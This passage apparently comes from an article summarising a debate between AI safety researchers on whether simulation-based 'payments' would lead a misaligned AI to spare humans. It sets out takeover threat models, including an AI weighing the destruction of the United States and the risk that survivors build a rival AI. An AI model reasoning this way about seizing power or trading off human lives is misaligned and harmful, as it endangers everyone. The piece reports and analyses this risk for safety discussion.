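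Soares also objected that successful humans would waste nearly all their payments, because they couldn't work out which AIs had actually won in other branches and would mostly simulate AIs that never existed. Matolcsi replied that a young AI also can't tell whether the details of its world are typical of real ones. If humans succeed half the time and run two simulations whenever they do, an AI that knows only this should think it has a two in three chance of being in a simulation, even if the simulated worlds look nothing like any real one. Matolcsi proposed a bet to be decided by a panel of judges, and Soares conceded the point while the two were settling the terms in private.

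He still thought the scheme amounted to aliens buying people from the AI that had defeated them. Simulators who would give the AI two stars for good behaviour could instead reveal themselves and buy the survivors openly. Some buyers might be kind or feel bound by an agreement, but others would have purposes of their own, so he expected the result to be strange more often than pleasant. Matolcsi still thought the simulations were useful, because without them an AI might discover that no friendly aliens were within reach and stop worrying about aliens.

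### What a small share would buy

Even if all this works, it gives an AI only a weak reason to spare people, and that reason is weakest during the takeover. Matolcsi would deduct planets from the reward for every death, but an AI racing against human armies or rival AIs would gain far more by winning than it would lose in deductions. He writes that the AI might have no reason to attack Papua New Guinea, but that the promise of planets wouldn't deter it from destroying the United States if that would help it win.

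Greenblatt added that the AI has to make the choices that require the largest sacrifices early, when it may be too unsophisticated to predict whether anyone would reward it. Another commenter thought the main drawback of sparing people was the risk that they would build a second AI before the first was secure. Matolcsi claimed only that his argument was a strong case against being more than 80 per cent sure that a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone. He approvingly quoted Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.
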